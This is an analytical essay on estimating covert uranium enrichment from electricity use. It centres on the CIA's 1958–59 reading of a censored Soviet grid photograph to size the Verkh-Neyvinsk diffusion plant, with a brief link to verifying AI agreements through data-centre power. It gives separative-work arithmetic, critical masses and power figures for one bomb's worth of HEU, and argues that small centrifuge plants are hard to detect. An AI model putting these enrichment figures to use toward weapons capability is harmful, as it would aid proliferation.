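# Electricity consumption as intelligence evidence of covert uranium enrichment

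## Why enrichment uses electricity and how output is estimated from it

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, above the 0.7% found in nature. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and a uranium bomb usually needs about 90%. Enrichment plants run on electricity, and the more enrichment a plant does, the more electricity it uses. An outsider who can work out a plant's electricity supply can therefore estimate how much bomb material it could make. The CIA used this method in 1958, when it reconstructed the power grid of the Urals to judge the size of a Soviet enrichment plant there.

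Estimating output from electricity use suited gaseous diffusion, the method behind the early American, Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes. Every plant now operating uses gas centrifuges, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and a centrifuge plant needs only a few percent of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same amount of enrichment. How well these estimates worked after the switch to centrifuges also matters for artificial intelligence, because some proposals for checking AI agreements would rely on the power use of data centres, while chips and training methods keep getting more efficient.

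### Why a bomb needs concentrated uranium-235

Isotopes are versions of one element whose atoms have different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. When a slow neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Slow neutrons do not split uranium-238, which absorbs some of them. Reactor designers can work around this, but a bomb needs uranium-235 nuclei packed closely together so that the reaction can run away before the metal blows itself apart.

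Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, reports that uranium metal containing less than about 10% uranium-235 cannot explode in any amount. Above that level, the critical mass, which is the least amount that can sustain a chain reaction, falls quickly as enrichment rises. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the critical mass of a bare sphere as about 750 kg at 20% and 58 kg at 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

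### Where the electricity goes

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so both methods separate them by their small difference in mass. Both use uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at a fairly low temperature. A molecule with a uranium-235 atom is about 1% lighter than one with uranium-238.

In a gas at one temperature, light molecules move slightly faster on average than heavy ones. In gaseous diffusion, the lighter molecules therefore strike a porous barrier more often, and a slightly larger share of them passes through. Each pass enriches the gas so little that a plant has to repeat the process well over a thousand times even to make reactor fuel.

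Most of the electricity in a diffusion plant goes into moving the gas. Each stage has a compressor that pushes the gas through a barrier, and the next compressor has to restore the pressure lost there. Compression heats the gas, so each stage also needs a heat exchanger, and the plant must get rid of the heat. At the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, each process building had its own cooling-water loop and steam tower, and roof vents let out hot air from under a ceiling at about 60 °C (Bernstein 2001, *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*). *Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth 1983), a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, attributed about 85% of the cost of diffusion to electricity.

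A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning the gas in a cylinder. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws off an enriched and a depleted stream. One centrifuge handles very little gas but separates it much better than a diffusion stage would. A centrifuge plant therefore needs far fewer stages and does not have to keep recompressing an enormous flow.

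An electric motor spins each centrifuge rotor (Habib, 2007, *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*). The rotor turns in a vacuum with little friction, so once it is up to speed the motor only has to make up small losses. The rest of the plant's electricity runs auxiliary equipment. *Developing Signatures-Based Safeguards for Enrichment Facilities* (Shoman, Honnold and colleagues) lists the main items in its computer model of a plant: stations that heat solid uranium hexafluoride into gas, pumps and heaters before the centrifuges, more pumps after them, and cold stations that turn the gas back into a solid.

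### Separative work and the electricity for one bomb

Comparing plants requires a measure of separation that does not depend on the machine. Engineers use the separative work unit (SWU). For any batch of uranium,

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

F, P and T are the masses, in kilograms, of the feed, the enriched product and the tails, which are the depleted uranium left over. The x values are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The value function, V, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how separated the isotopes are. Separative work is the value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed. It is measured in kilograms and is not work in the physicist's sense, as Energy Education's *Separative work unit* points out. The energy needed per SWU depends on the machine.

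The IAEA's accounting threshold for HEU is 25 kg of uranium-235, which at 90% enrichment is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium. To produce this from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) with tails at 0.3%, a plant must process about 6,060 kg of feed and discard about 6,035 kg of tails. The formula then gives roughly 49 + 34,830 − 29,520, or 5,360 SWU. Boyer reports the same figure, along with a rule of thumb of about 5,000 SWU for this quantity.

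Nearly all the uranium ends up as tails, so the calculated separative work is the difference between two large numbers and changes considerably with the tails level. Lowering the tails to 0.2% raises the work needed for the same product to about 6,300 SWU but cuts the feed to 4.9 tonnes. A state with plenty of uranium and little enrichment capacity would accept higher tails to save separative work, while a state with ample capacity and little uranium would choose lower tails.

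Converting between electricity and SWU requires the plant's specific energy use, the kilowatt-hours it needs for each SWU. The sources agree on diffusion, with Bernstein giving 2,400 kWh and the World Nuclear Association 2,400 to 2,500. Estimates for centrifuges vary much more. The association gives 40 to 50 kWh for modern plants, and Boyer's ratio of one-fiftieth of diffusion comes to about the same. In 1983, Mahrenholz and Quasebarth put centrifuge use at 5% of that for diffusion, or 120 kWh, and Bernstein's "about 10 times lower" implies 240. Some of this spread probably reflects better machines, and some may come from whether an author counted electricity for the rotors alone or for the whole building. For a small modern plant, 50 to 100 kWh seems a fair range.

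So 5,000 SWU takes about 12 million kWh by diffusion, an average of 1.4 MW over a year. The same work takes 250,000 to 500,000 kWh by centrifuge, an average of about 30 to 60 kW, or roughly what a few dozen American homes use.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) similarly concludes, on engineering grounds, that a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator. The arithmetic supports this claim, and the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces the passage containing it.

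Kemp's contrast with K-25, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needs more care. By Kemp's account, K-25 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit by 1945, but in a later lecture at MIT, Kemp put its capacity at only 20 weapons a year. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, enriching uranium for 20 weapons a year takes about 27 MW, which would not run one large industrial city. The earliest equipment was presumably less efficient, and early bombs used more uranium, but it is hard to see how these differences could explain the whole gap.

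The lecture also states that about 2,500 centrifuges could match K-25's output using as much electricity as an office building. This slightly understates their consumption. At 50 kWh per SWU, the centrifuges would draw nearly 600 kW, which is more than most offices of comparable size but would hardly stand out in a town.

### Why the Soviet signal was so large

Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year by diffusion takes 1.4 MW, no more than a modest factory uses. That is surprisingly little for a process known for its heavy electricity use. The Soviet plants stood out because the programme made material for thousands of weapons.

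Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that the Soviet Union produced about 1,250 tonnes of 90% HEU, give or take 120, before it stopped in 1988. Russia still had 760 tonnes in 2010, enough for more than 30,000 warheads at 20 kg each. Total production was some 45,000 times the quantity in the example above, or about 1,150 bombs' worth a year over roughly four decades. The table shows the average power each method would need at that rate and for a programme that makes one bomb a year.

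| Method | One bomb's worth a year | About 1,150 bombs' worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion, 2,400 kWh per SWU | 1.4 MW | 1,600 MW |
| Gas centrifuge, 50 to 100 kWh per SWU | 30 to 60 kW | 33 to 66 MW |

Switching from diffusion to centrifuges reduces the electrical load by a factor of 24 to 48, and going from a superpower's programme to a beginner's reduces it by a factor of more than a thousand. The entry for one bomb a year by diffusion is artificial, since diffusion works best in very large plants and a tiny one would probably waste more power. Still, the two reductions multiply for a new nuclear state with centrifuges, which differs in both process and scale from the unusual target that an analyst trained on the Soviet Union would know.

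The American programme was just as visible. The World Nuclear Association cites an estimate that enrichment used 7% of all US electricity at the height of the Cold War.

### From power to output in four steps

Working backwards from power to output, an analyst has to find the site, measure its electricity supply, assume a specific energy use, and assume how many hours the plant ran and between which enrichment levels. The core of it is one line of arithmetic:

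SWU per year = power supply in kW × share of it that reaches the enrichment process × hours of operation ÷ specific energy use.

Dividing the result by the SWU needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb gives the number of bombs. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

The estimate leaves out the entire output of any plant that analysts have not found, however careful the rest of their work, and it includes output that does not exist if they mistake a smelter for an enrichment plant. Diffusion plants were easier to find because large ones had to be close to large power stations. At Tricastin in southern France, the World Nuclear Association notes, most of the output of four 915 MW reactors went to the diffusion plant beside them. This is consistent with the plant's capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, which at 2,400 kWh per SWU would need about 3,000 MW of the reactors' 3,660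 MW. A centrifuge plant does not need to be near a large power station.

Analysts who have located a site mostly see its equipment. Power lines, transformers and generating units show the most power a plant could draw, which may be well above what it does draw. A town or another factory may also share the line. Treating capacity as consumption, or attributing all the power on a shared line to the plant, inflates the estimate, while missing a generator inside the fence lowers it. Output also depends on energy, the total electricity used over time, whereas a single observation gives only power, the rate of use at one moment.

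Estimating output from electricity use requires an assumption about how much energy the plant uses per SWU. This depends on the enrichment technology and is uncertain even when the technology is known. According to Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, the three American diffusion plants drew about 6,000 MW and had a capacity of 27.3 million SWU a year, which works out to roughly 1,900 kWh per SWU. The usual figure is 2,400 kWh. The plants may have been running below capacity, or Mahrenholz and Quasebarth may have rounded the power figure. A foreign analyst who knew the 6,000 MW and applied the usual figure would have underestimated American capacity by a fifth.

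That mistake is tolerable, but mistaking one enrichment technology for another can make the output estimate far too high or too low. A plant that draws a steady 100 MW could make enough HEU for about 68 bombs a year if it uses diffusion, but enough for more than 3,200 if it uses centrifuges that need 50 kWh per SWU.

Operating hours are the easiest assumption to make for centrifuges, which run continuously for years because stopping and restarting them is costly. A diffusion plant has more reason to cut back when power is scarce, because electricity is most of its cost.

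The enrichment levels are harder to estimate. Uncertainty about the tails level alone adds about 5% either way to Podvig's estimate of Soviet production, and that estimate draws on decades of information that no analyst had during the Cold War. The enrichment of the feed matters far more. Boyer calculates that the bomb in the example takes 1,981 SWU instead of 5,360 if the feed is reactor fuel enriched to 3.5%, and only 520 if the feed is enriched to 19.75%. A secret plant that receives enriched uranium from a declared one could therefore run on about a tenth of the electricity an analyst would expect.

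Estimating weapons production also requires knowing what the plant is for. A large power reactor uses about 140,000 SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association, and the same work would make HEU for 26 bombs. The Soviet Union produced 400 million SWU up to the end of 1987, of which Podvig assigns only 264 million to weapons-grade uranium. Most of the rest went into fuel for power stations, exports and naval reactors. An analyst who knew the exact total but assumed that all of it went into bombs would have overestimated the enrichment work done for weapons by about half.

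Because the estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities, modest uncertainty in each can produce a wide range. For the 100 MW supply, plausible assumptions give outputs that differ by a factor of two, even if the analyst has correctly identified diffusion and a weapons purpose. If 70% of the power reaches the process for 8,000 hours a year at 2,500 kWh per SWU, the plant makes enough enriched uranium for about 40 bombs a year. If 95% reaches it all year round at 1,900 kWh per SWU, it makes enough for about 80.

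### Whether a plant exists, whether it runs, and how much it makes

Electricity can bear on three separate questions about enrichment, and an answer to one of them is often no help with the others.

A line carrying hundreds of megawatts to a closed site with no visible industry is good evidence of hidden activity, and in the 1950s diffusion was a strong candidate. The absence of such a load rules out a large diffusion plant, but not a centrifuge plant that needs only 30 to 60 kW. Kemp, whose article draws partly on once-secret American and British government studies of the centrifuge, concludes that a clandestine programme is enormously difficult to detect.

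It is much easier to tell whether a known diffusion plant is running, because nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. Bernstein compared satellite images of Portsmouth from 1991 and 1994 and found that the heat from a large diffusion plant would very likely reveal that it was operating, in clear weather and for most of the year. Between the two images, the operator had shut down most of the stages in one of the three process buildings, and that building looked cooler relative to its neighbours in the later image. Bernstein did not think the data were good enough to be sure the method could detect such a change. Centrifuge plants gave off too little heat, from too small a roof, for the commercial satellites of the time to monitor them.

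Governments care most about what a plant makes and how much, and estimating this requires all four steps to go right. Heat images are no substitute because, Bernstein writes, they would miss a rearrangement of stages inside a single building, whatever their resolution.

Even a perfect measurement of a centrifuge plant's electricity use would not show whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material, because the machines spin at much the same speed and draw much the same power either way. A diffusion plant takes about a year to switch from one to the other because so much gas has to work its way through. Kemp told the MIT class that a centrifuge plant takes about a day.

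## Measuring the power supply of the Soviet plant in the Urals, 1958–1959

In February 1954 the American intelligence agencies had a working estimate of how much plutonium the Soviet Union could make, but very little idea how much uranium it was enriching. They set out what they knew in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written judgment agreed by all the agencies. Its summary, the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), says they had "only meager evidence" on isotope separation. They could not estimate how much enrichment capacity the Soviet Union had installed or planned, and called this "one of the most serious gaps" in their information on the programme.

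For plutonium, the agencies could put a range on the total power of Soviet reactors, 900 to 1,200 MW in 1952 and 1953. For uranium-235, they averaged several guesses, all consistent with the evidence, about what the Soviet Union might have done. That average mattered a great deal because one of the two example stockpiles in the NIE contained 80 one-megaton uranium bombs by mid-1957, and those bombs made up more than four-fifths of that stockpile's explosive power.

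Germans who had worked in the Soviet atomic programme filled part of the gap. The Soviet Union had recruited German scientists after the war and put prisoners of war to work alongside them, and it let most of them go home in 1954 and 1955. Henry Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes what he and other CIA analysts learned from them. One former prisoner explained how the Soviets made the porous barrier for gaseous diffusion from nickel powder backed by nickel mesh. Several others knew that German scientists had visited the plant that used the barrier, but they knew the plant only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk people drank there.

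The analysts had two candidate sites for Kefirstadt in the northern Urals, Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. They leaned towards Nizhnyaya Tura because the Soviets had built a large power station there after the war. Scientists who returned in April 1955 and then defected identified it as Verkh-Neyvinsk. The analysts had looked for the plant beside the power station, even though high-voltage lines could carry the electricity a hundred miles. They now presumed that such a line ran south from Nizhnyaya Tura to the enrichment plant, because the Soviet technical press had mentioned construction of one.

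The Germans had not settled how big the plant was. An aerial photograph would have helped, and Lowenhaupt, in *Mission to Birch Woods*, recalls pressing for one as early as 1949. He proposed flying a bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, refused permission. In August 1957 the U-2, an American spy plane, photographed another enrichment plant, near Tomsk in Siberia, but according to the popular historian John D. Gresham, no U-2 had yet photographed the nuclear sites in the Urals.

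### Megawatts and kilowatt-hours

*The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA tried instead to estimate the plant's size from its power supply. Lowenhaupt wrote the article for other intelligence officers, and the agency released it only in 1994. He took part in the work and clearly admired the colleague who did most of it, so his praise deserves some skepticism, although he is open about the mistakes they made.

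Charles Reeves had controlled the generation and flow of power around Boston for the Boston Edison Company. His job at the CIA was to collect data on power stations and transmission lines near Soviet atomic sites and work out how much power each site drew. The Urals had three such sites. Kyshtym, south of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), made plutonium. The Verkh-Neyvinsk plant lay north of the city, and farther north was Nizhnyaya Tura, whose purpose the CIA did not know.

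Reeves traced the flow of power through the grid in megawatts. An engineer who knows which generators feed which lines, and where the lines go, can calculate roughly how much power reaches each point, because the power that flows into a junction has to flow out.

Economists in the CIA's Electric Power Branch were working on the same question in kilowatt-hours. They estimated how much electricity a region generated, subtracted their estimate of what ordinary users consumed, and attributed the remainder to the atomic sites. Kilowatt-hours suited them because most industrial loads rise and fall.

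Subtracting ordinary use from total generation is unreliable when the remainder is small. If a region generates 5,000 MW on average and its ordinary users take 4,000 MW, the true remainder is 1,000 MW. Economists who overestimate generation by 10% and underestimate ordinary use by 10% will get 1,900 MW, and those who make the opposite errors will get 100 MW. They will also attribute the power used by any factory they have missed to atomic plants. Reeves needed a correct map of the grid rather than an account of every factory in the region, but a single unknown line into a plant could make his estimate wrong.

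CIA managers doubted, with some reason, that either method, or the two together, would ever give reliable figures. The Soviet government classified information about electric power in the Urals, censored whatever appeared in print, and kept foreigners out of most of the region. The CIA's only serious descriptions of the whole network were two 1944 reports that German intelligence had prepared for its general staff.

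### The board in the photograph

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in the July issue of *Ogonyok*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A large board on the wall looked like a diagram of the region's main power stations, substations and transmission lines. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped out part of the board.

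Reeves thought the censor had probably removed anything useful. He had never seen a Soviet control room, and he knew of nobody in America or Britain who could read the symbols. Lowenhaupt kept badgering him anyway. Over several days of arguments, most of which Lowenhaupt says he lost, they broke the problem into questions they might be able to answer with outside evidence.

They first had to establish what area the board covered. It might show only the surroundings of Sverdlovsk, or the whole Urals and some neighbouring provinces. It might include just the main lines, at 220 and 110 kilovolts (kV), or many smaller ones as well. The network ran roughly north to south, so north and south could be at the left and right of the picture, but the layout looked scrambled and Reeves could not be sure that it followed the map.

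The board consisted of rectangular panels, some with many kinds of symbol and others with few. Reeves and Lowenhaupt guessed that the complicated panels were power stations and the simple ones substations. The dots on the simple panels could be transformers or switches. If they were transformers, Reeves could estimate the power through a large substation within narrow limits, but if they were switches, he would have to calculate it from the number of lines and the output of the power stations that fed them. Counting the dots was also risky, because each line has three conductors and each switch is really three switches, which the board might or might not show separately.

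On the complicated panels, the dots on the side away from the lines might be generators. If so, Reeves could match a panel to a station by counting the dots, but only if he already knew how many generators the station had. He was certain of the number at only two of the large steam-driven stations, both of which a British delegation had visited in 1957. The Mid-Urals station north of Sverdlovsk had five generators, and the South Urals station near Chelyabinsk had eight. For Nizhnyaya Tura, he had a press report that mentioned its eleventh and twelfth boilers, but he could not tell how many generators those boilers served.

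### Working outwards from the Kama station

Reeves eventually recognised one panel, in the lower left corner of the picture, as the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. The arrangement of its transmission lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. The station was unusual in having 24 small generators, and the panel was long enough to hold a lot of them, but Lowenhaupt objected that a meter in front of the panel hid the dots, so nobody could count them.

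From there Reeves could follow the lines. Soviet publications had reported the construction, between 1955 and 1957, of two 220 kV lines from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. Another 220 kV line ran north to South Substation from the South Urals station by way of Chelyabinsk and Kamensk. He traced these connections across the photograph and identified the panel at each end.

This gave Reeves a way to test his reading of the symbols. If the panel at the far right was the South Urals station, it should have eight generator dots, and it did. Because he had reached that panel by following the lines, the match supported both his identification of the panel and his guess about the dots. Another panel, in about the right place for the Mid-Urals station, had five dots. He could also now tell that the board covered all of the Urals and adjoining provinces and showed mostly 220 and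 110 kV lines, with south towards the right and east towards the top.

As the work went on, he compared more panels with whatever he could find in print.

| Power station | Generators Reeves read on the board | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kama | Hidden behind a meter | 24 small generators |
| South Urals | 8 | 8, from the British visit and a diagram in a Soviet journal |
| Mid-Urals | 5 | 5, from the British visit |
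| Nizhnyaya Tura | 9 | Mention of generator no. 9 in a Soviet book of late 1958 |
| Verkhniy Tagil | 5 | Brief references to 6 or 7 |
| Argayash, near Kyshtym | 7 | None on the number; at full capacity by 1957 |

Only Verkhniy Tagil did not fit. Reeves concluded that just five of its generators were running at the time of the picture, and he used this to date the picture to between mid-1957 and July 1958. This explanation is sensible, but because he chose the date to fit the count, the panel added no support to his reading of the board.

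### The line that ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk

Reeves needed three more months to feel sure of the details and another two to work out what they implied. He later said he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt suspected the true total was higher, because Reeves probably remembered only the more important items.

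Some of the best material was in Soviet publications that anyone could read. A 1948 journal article described a plan, presented at a conference in Moscow, for expanding power in the Urals. Reeves assumed that most of the expansion was for atomic energy and used the plan as a guide to what the Soviets had since built, and he turned out to be right. A Soviet book published in late 1958 to celebrate forty years of electric power in the Urals included a reliable diagram of the network in 1945. Reeves also found a copy of the *Ogonyok* photograph that showed slightly more of the top, and inferred from it that there was a 220 kV substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk, presumably for the enrichment plant.

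Reeves still could not explain the northern part of the grid. The technical press had reported that two 220 kV lines were being built from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one line reaching South Substation from the north. The cropping had removed the section that might have shown where the other line went. He did not know the location of South Substation to within 20 miles, and nobody had reported a 220 kV line running north to south through Sverdlovsk. He therefore had to consider whether "South Substation" was a cover name for the substation at the enrichment plant, which would have meant that he had misplaced the panel with the most connections on the board.

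Reeves gathered every prisoner's report and ground photograph that described or showed transmission lines near Sverdlovsk, and plotted the lines on a large map. Most of this material had come in response to requests he made two years earlier. From it he traced a loop of 110 kV lines east of the city and parts of another to the west, but he could not locate the substation.

Balloon photographs helped Reeves locate South Substation. In a programme called Genetrix, the United States had sent unmanned balloons with cameras drifting across the Soviet Union. A transmission line through forest leaves a long clearing that is visible from above, and one balloon had photographed the clearing for the Kama lines west of Sverdlovsk. The clearing was far south of where Reeves expected it, so South Substation had to be well south of the city and could not be the one at the enrichment plant. He checked this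 against a report of 85 miles of new line between South Substation and Kamensk, which matched the distance on the map. From the width of the clearing in another photograph, he judged that a branch to the town of Polevskoy probably held two 110 kV lines, which let him identify one more panel.

Reeves accounted for the missing line using the anniversary book, which gave the length of the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles and its opening date as August 1951. He measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached only Verkh-Neyvinsk. He then compared several other distances with all his figures for the miles of line built in each quarter or year, and he could explain every figure. Two lines ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Verkh-Neyvinsk, and only one went on to South Substation. The book had given the first line's correct length but had in effect concealed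 its destination.

Another balloon, recovered from water in Iceland, had photographed the route farther north. The lines bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Lowenhaupt concluded that the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the atomic site beside it and the enrichment plant. Two years later, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) reported the same two lines, although haze made it impossible to rule out a branch to Nizhniy Tagil.

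### The estimates of April 1959

Reeves could now list the lines that supplied the Verkh-Neyvinsk complex, three at 220 kV and seven at 110 kV. These lines gave only a rough upper limit on the power supply, and the capacity of the power stations feeding them was more informative. The National Photographic Interpretation Center later put the Nizhnyaya Tura station at 550 MW and the Verkhniy Tagil station, which mainly served the enrichment plant, at 800 MW, with another 200 MW under construction at Verkhniy Tagil. Verkhniy Tagil was probably smaller when the *Ogonyok* photographer visited Sverdlovsk, but stations of this size could plausibly support a load of about 1,000 MW.

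In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to the Verkh-Neyvinsk plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge consumed. He estimated the supply to Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, and to Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 MW.

The margin is probably wider for Kyshtym because stations to the north, south and west could back up the Argayash station, which supplied most of the site's power. The capacity of any one station therefore revealed less about the load. Electricity is also a poorer guide to output at a plutonium site, because a reactor makes plutonium roughly in proportion to the heat it generates and uses electricity mainly to pump cooling water.

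The figure for Nizhnyaya Tura did not show what the site was for. According to Lowenhaupt, the Soviets made and stored nuclear weapons there. Podvig found that the first diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk initially enriched uranium to only 75%, and that an electromagnetic separation facility, also at Nizhnyaya Tura, then brought it up to 90%. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* dates the end of enrichment there to the late 1950s. While still looking for Kefirstadt, the CIA's analysts had wondered whether the Soviets were using more than one separation process, and they were. The returned Germans seem to have steered the analysts away from the idea, since Lowenhaupt wrote that the electromagnetic work at the Germans' laboratory had never gone into practical use.

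### The U-2 check

A U-2 flight confirmed some of Reeves's work within the year. Marty Knutson, whom Gresham names as the pilot, flew over the Urals on 9 July 1959. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the flight could not test the 150 MW estimate. The photographs of Nizhnyaya Tura showed the substations Reeves had predicted. The substations at Verkh-Neyvinsk were much as he had deduced, except for one that the *Ogonyok* picture had cut off.

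The photographs also confirmed that the dots nearest the transmission lines stood for switches, as Reeves had thought, so he had been right to calculate power from the lines and generating stations. If he had taken the dots for transformers, his whole estimate would have been based on a misreading.

After studying the U-2 photographs in detail, the CIA concluded that the estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk was about 10% too high. That implies a supply of roughly 900 MW, well inside the margin Reeves had given. Lowenhaupt calls the estimate "a truly remarkable achievement from a censored photograph".

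It was a remarkable achievement, but the 10% is the difference between two American estimates, not an error measured against Soviet meter readings. Photographs do not show power directly, so the interpreters must have estimated the load from the equipment they could see. The *Ogonyok* picture was also at least a year older than the U-2 photographs, and Lowenhaupt does not explain how the comparison allowed for any growth in between. Still, the U-2 photographs showed equipment that Reeves had known only from printed sources and a partial diagram, and they would probably have revealed a serious mistake in his map of the grid.

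### Why the method worked here

Reeves already knew where the plant was and which process it used when he began, because returning Germans had told the CIA. On the board, the atomic sites stood out as large substations that weren't needed to supply a city, but an aluminium works could look much the same, and the power station at Kamensk mainly supplied one. Without the Germans' information, Reeves might have found a large unexplained load at Verkh-Neyvinsk, but he would have had to guess what was using it.

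The plant's power supply was also largely separate from that of other consumers. If its electricity had come through the interconnected lines around Sverdlovsk, Reeves would have had to subtract the city's consumption and would have faced the same problem as the economists. The separation was incomplete because one 220 kV line continued south from Verkh-Neyvinsk and the Mid-Urals station served both Sverdlovsk and the plant. Uncertainty about how much power flowed along these connections may explain part of the 15% margin.

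A diffusion plant runs day and night at a nearly constant load, so a figure in megawatts is much more useful than it would be for a town. Supply capacity tends to be close to what the plant uses, because its engineers do not have to provide for a large evening peak. Annual consumption is also easy to calculate, since a steady 1,000 MW comes to about 8.8 billion kWh a year.

Over several years, however, the load could change a great deal. According to Podvig, the Soviets brought the largest diffusion plant at the site into operation in stages between 1955 and 1957, and they began upgrading the equipment in 1958. An estimate of the stockpile depends on how much the plant had made since it opened, so the CIA needed figures for the power supply in every year, not just the latest. Reeves and the economic analysts, whose methods management had doubted, spent another year reconstructing the supply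 for 1947 to 1957.

Soviet secrecy was severe, and Lowenhaupt thought the censor "knew his business". Bukharin describes nuclear cities that appeared on no map, surrounded by double fences and an outer zone where non-residents could not even pick mushrooms. Soviet planners also considered aerial photography. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, urged Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw it, to put the plutonium plant beside a lake, because otherwise it would need cooling towers, and their steam would reveal its location.

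The grid was harder to hide than the plant because it also served ordinary towns and factories, and its engineers wrote for trade journals and showed foreign delegations around. The censor could tape over a name on the board, but the pattern of lines was still visible. Open publications gave the lengths, voltages and opening dates that Reeves needed to restore the names. A censor reviewing one article at a time would have had little reason to treat the length of a power line as secret.

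The CIA learned from this work how much electricity went into the plant. To estimate how much enriched uranium came out, analysts also needed to know how much electricity the plant used per unit of enrichment, which they could not get from the trade press or the U-2 photographs. Bukharin notes that as late as 1965, American intelligence had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but was very uncertain how efficiently the plants used it.

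## Estimating Soviet uranium output from power in the 1960s

The Soviet Union had four diffusion plants, the first at Verkh-Neyvinsk and the other three in Siberia. According to Podvig, the plant near Tomsk began operating in July 1953, the one at Angarsk in October 1957 and the one at Zelenogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk, in October 1962. Bukharin writes that American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that made material for bombs by 1965.

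### Tomsk and Angarsk

Electricity played no part in finding the Tomsk plant. Lowenhaupt, who chose the nuclear targets for the U-2 flights of August 1957, relied mainly on two pieces of evidence. A German tailor who had been a prisoner of war had seen some 12,000 convicts go to work in a fenced area north of the city in 1949. American laboratories had also found traces of slightly enriched uranium on a fur hat from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk.

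The U-2 photographs then showed a power station of about 400 MW, which the Soviets were enlarging, and connections to a second station and to the regional grid. Four diffusion buildings were working and a fifth was under construction. Lowenhaupt estimated that the Tomsk plant was about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge, which drew some 2,000 MW. If power use is proportional to size, Tomsk drew about 330 MW. The power station could have supplied that much, but it also served reactors and a town.

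A photograph could not show how long the plant had been running, but in the spring of 1958 a defector who had served in a construction brigade at the site supplied many of the missing dates.

Angarsk was a larger target. *Plant # 820*, a Russian account written for the plant's fiftieth anniversary, describes four diffusion buildings with a total length of 4 km. The plant had its own coal-fired station of more than 1,000 MW, and later a 500 kV line from the hydroelectric station at Bratsk. In 1963 the plant needed 1,500 MW, which the account puts at about 4% of all Soviet electricity.

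American analysts were slow to confirm the enrichment plant at Angarsk, near Lake Baikal. *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, an archive's summary of an American estimate from about 1961, lists two identified diffusion plants and a "probable" third near the lake, although the Angarsk plant had by then been producing for more than three years. Heavy electricity use was less suspicious there than at Verkh-Neyvinsk because the Soviet government was developing industry across the region to use the power of the Angara River, including an aluminium plant at Bratsk and an oil refinery at Angarsk itself.

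### Satellite pictures of the Urals grid

In July 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center reported on electric power in the Urals, using new satellite photographs and older U-2 ones. Its interpreters had to survey the region's power supply, trace two lines that the Soviets were believed to be building from the town of Asbest towards Verkh-Neyvinsk or Kamensk, and look south of Sverdlovsk for new industry that might explain why the region had so much generating capacity.

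Cloud hid most of the important areas in the satellite pictures. It completely covered the area between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh-Neyvinsk, which contained the lines Reeves had worked to trace. Between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk, the interpreters could see the ground only through a few gaps, and even there haze or drifting snow obscured it. Kyshtym, Kamensk, Asbest and Chelyabinsk were under heavy overcast. The pictures were most useful farther west, away from the known atomic sites, and the only significant power station they added was a 170 MW hydroelectric plant on the Ufa River.

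The interpreters still estimated that the region had 6,500 MW available, plus whatever came in on a long-distance line from the Volga. Another 3,500 to 4,000 MW was planned or under construction. Many of these figures came from sources other than photographs. For the Kama, Kamensk and Argayash stations, for example, the interpreters relied on reported capacities.

The search for new industry "proved fruitless", but it covered only the ground that was free of cloud. The interpreters also found no trace of the two power lines from Asbest, under the same limitation. Because cloud hid much of the area, these results are only weak evidence that the factories and lines did not exist.

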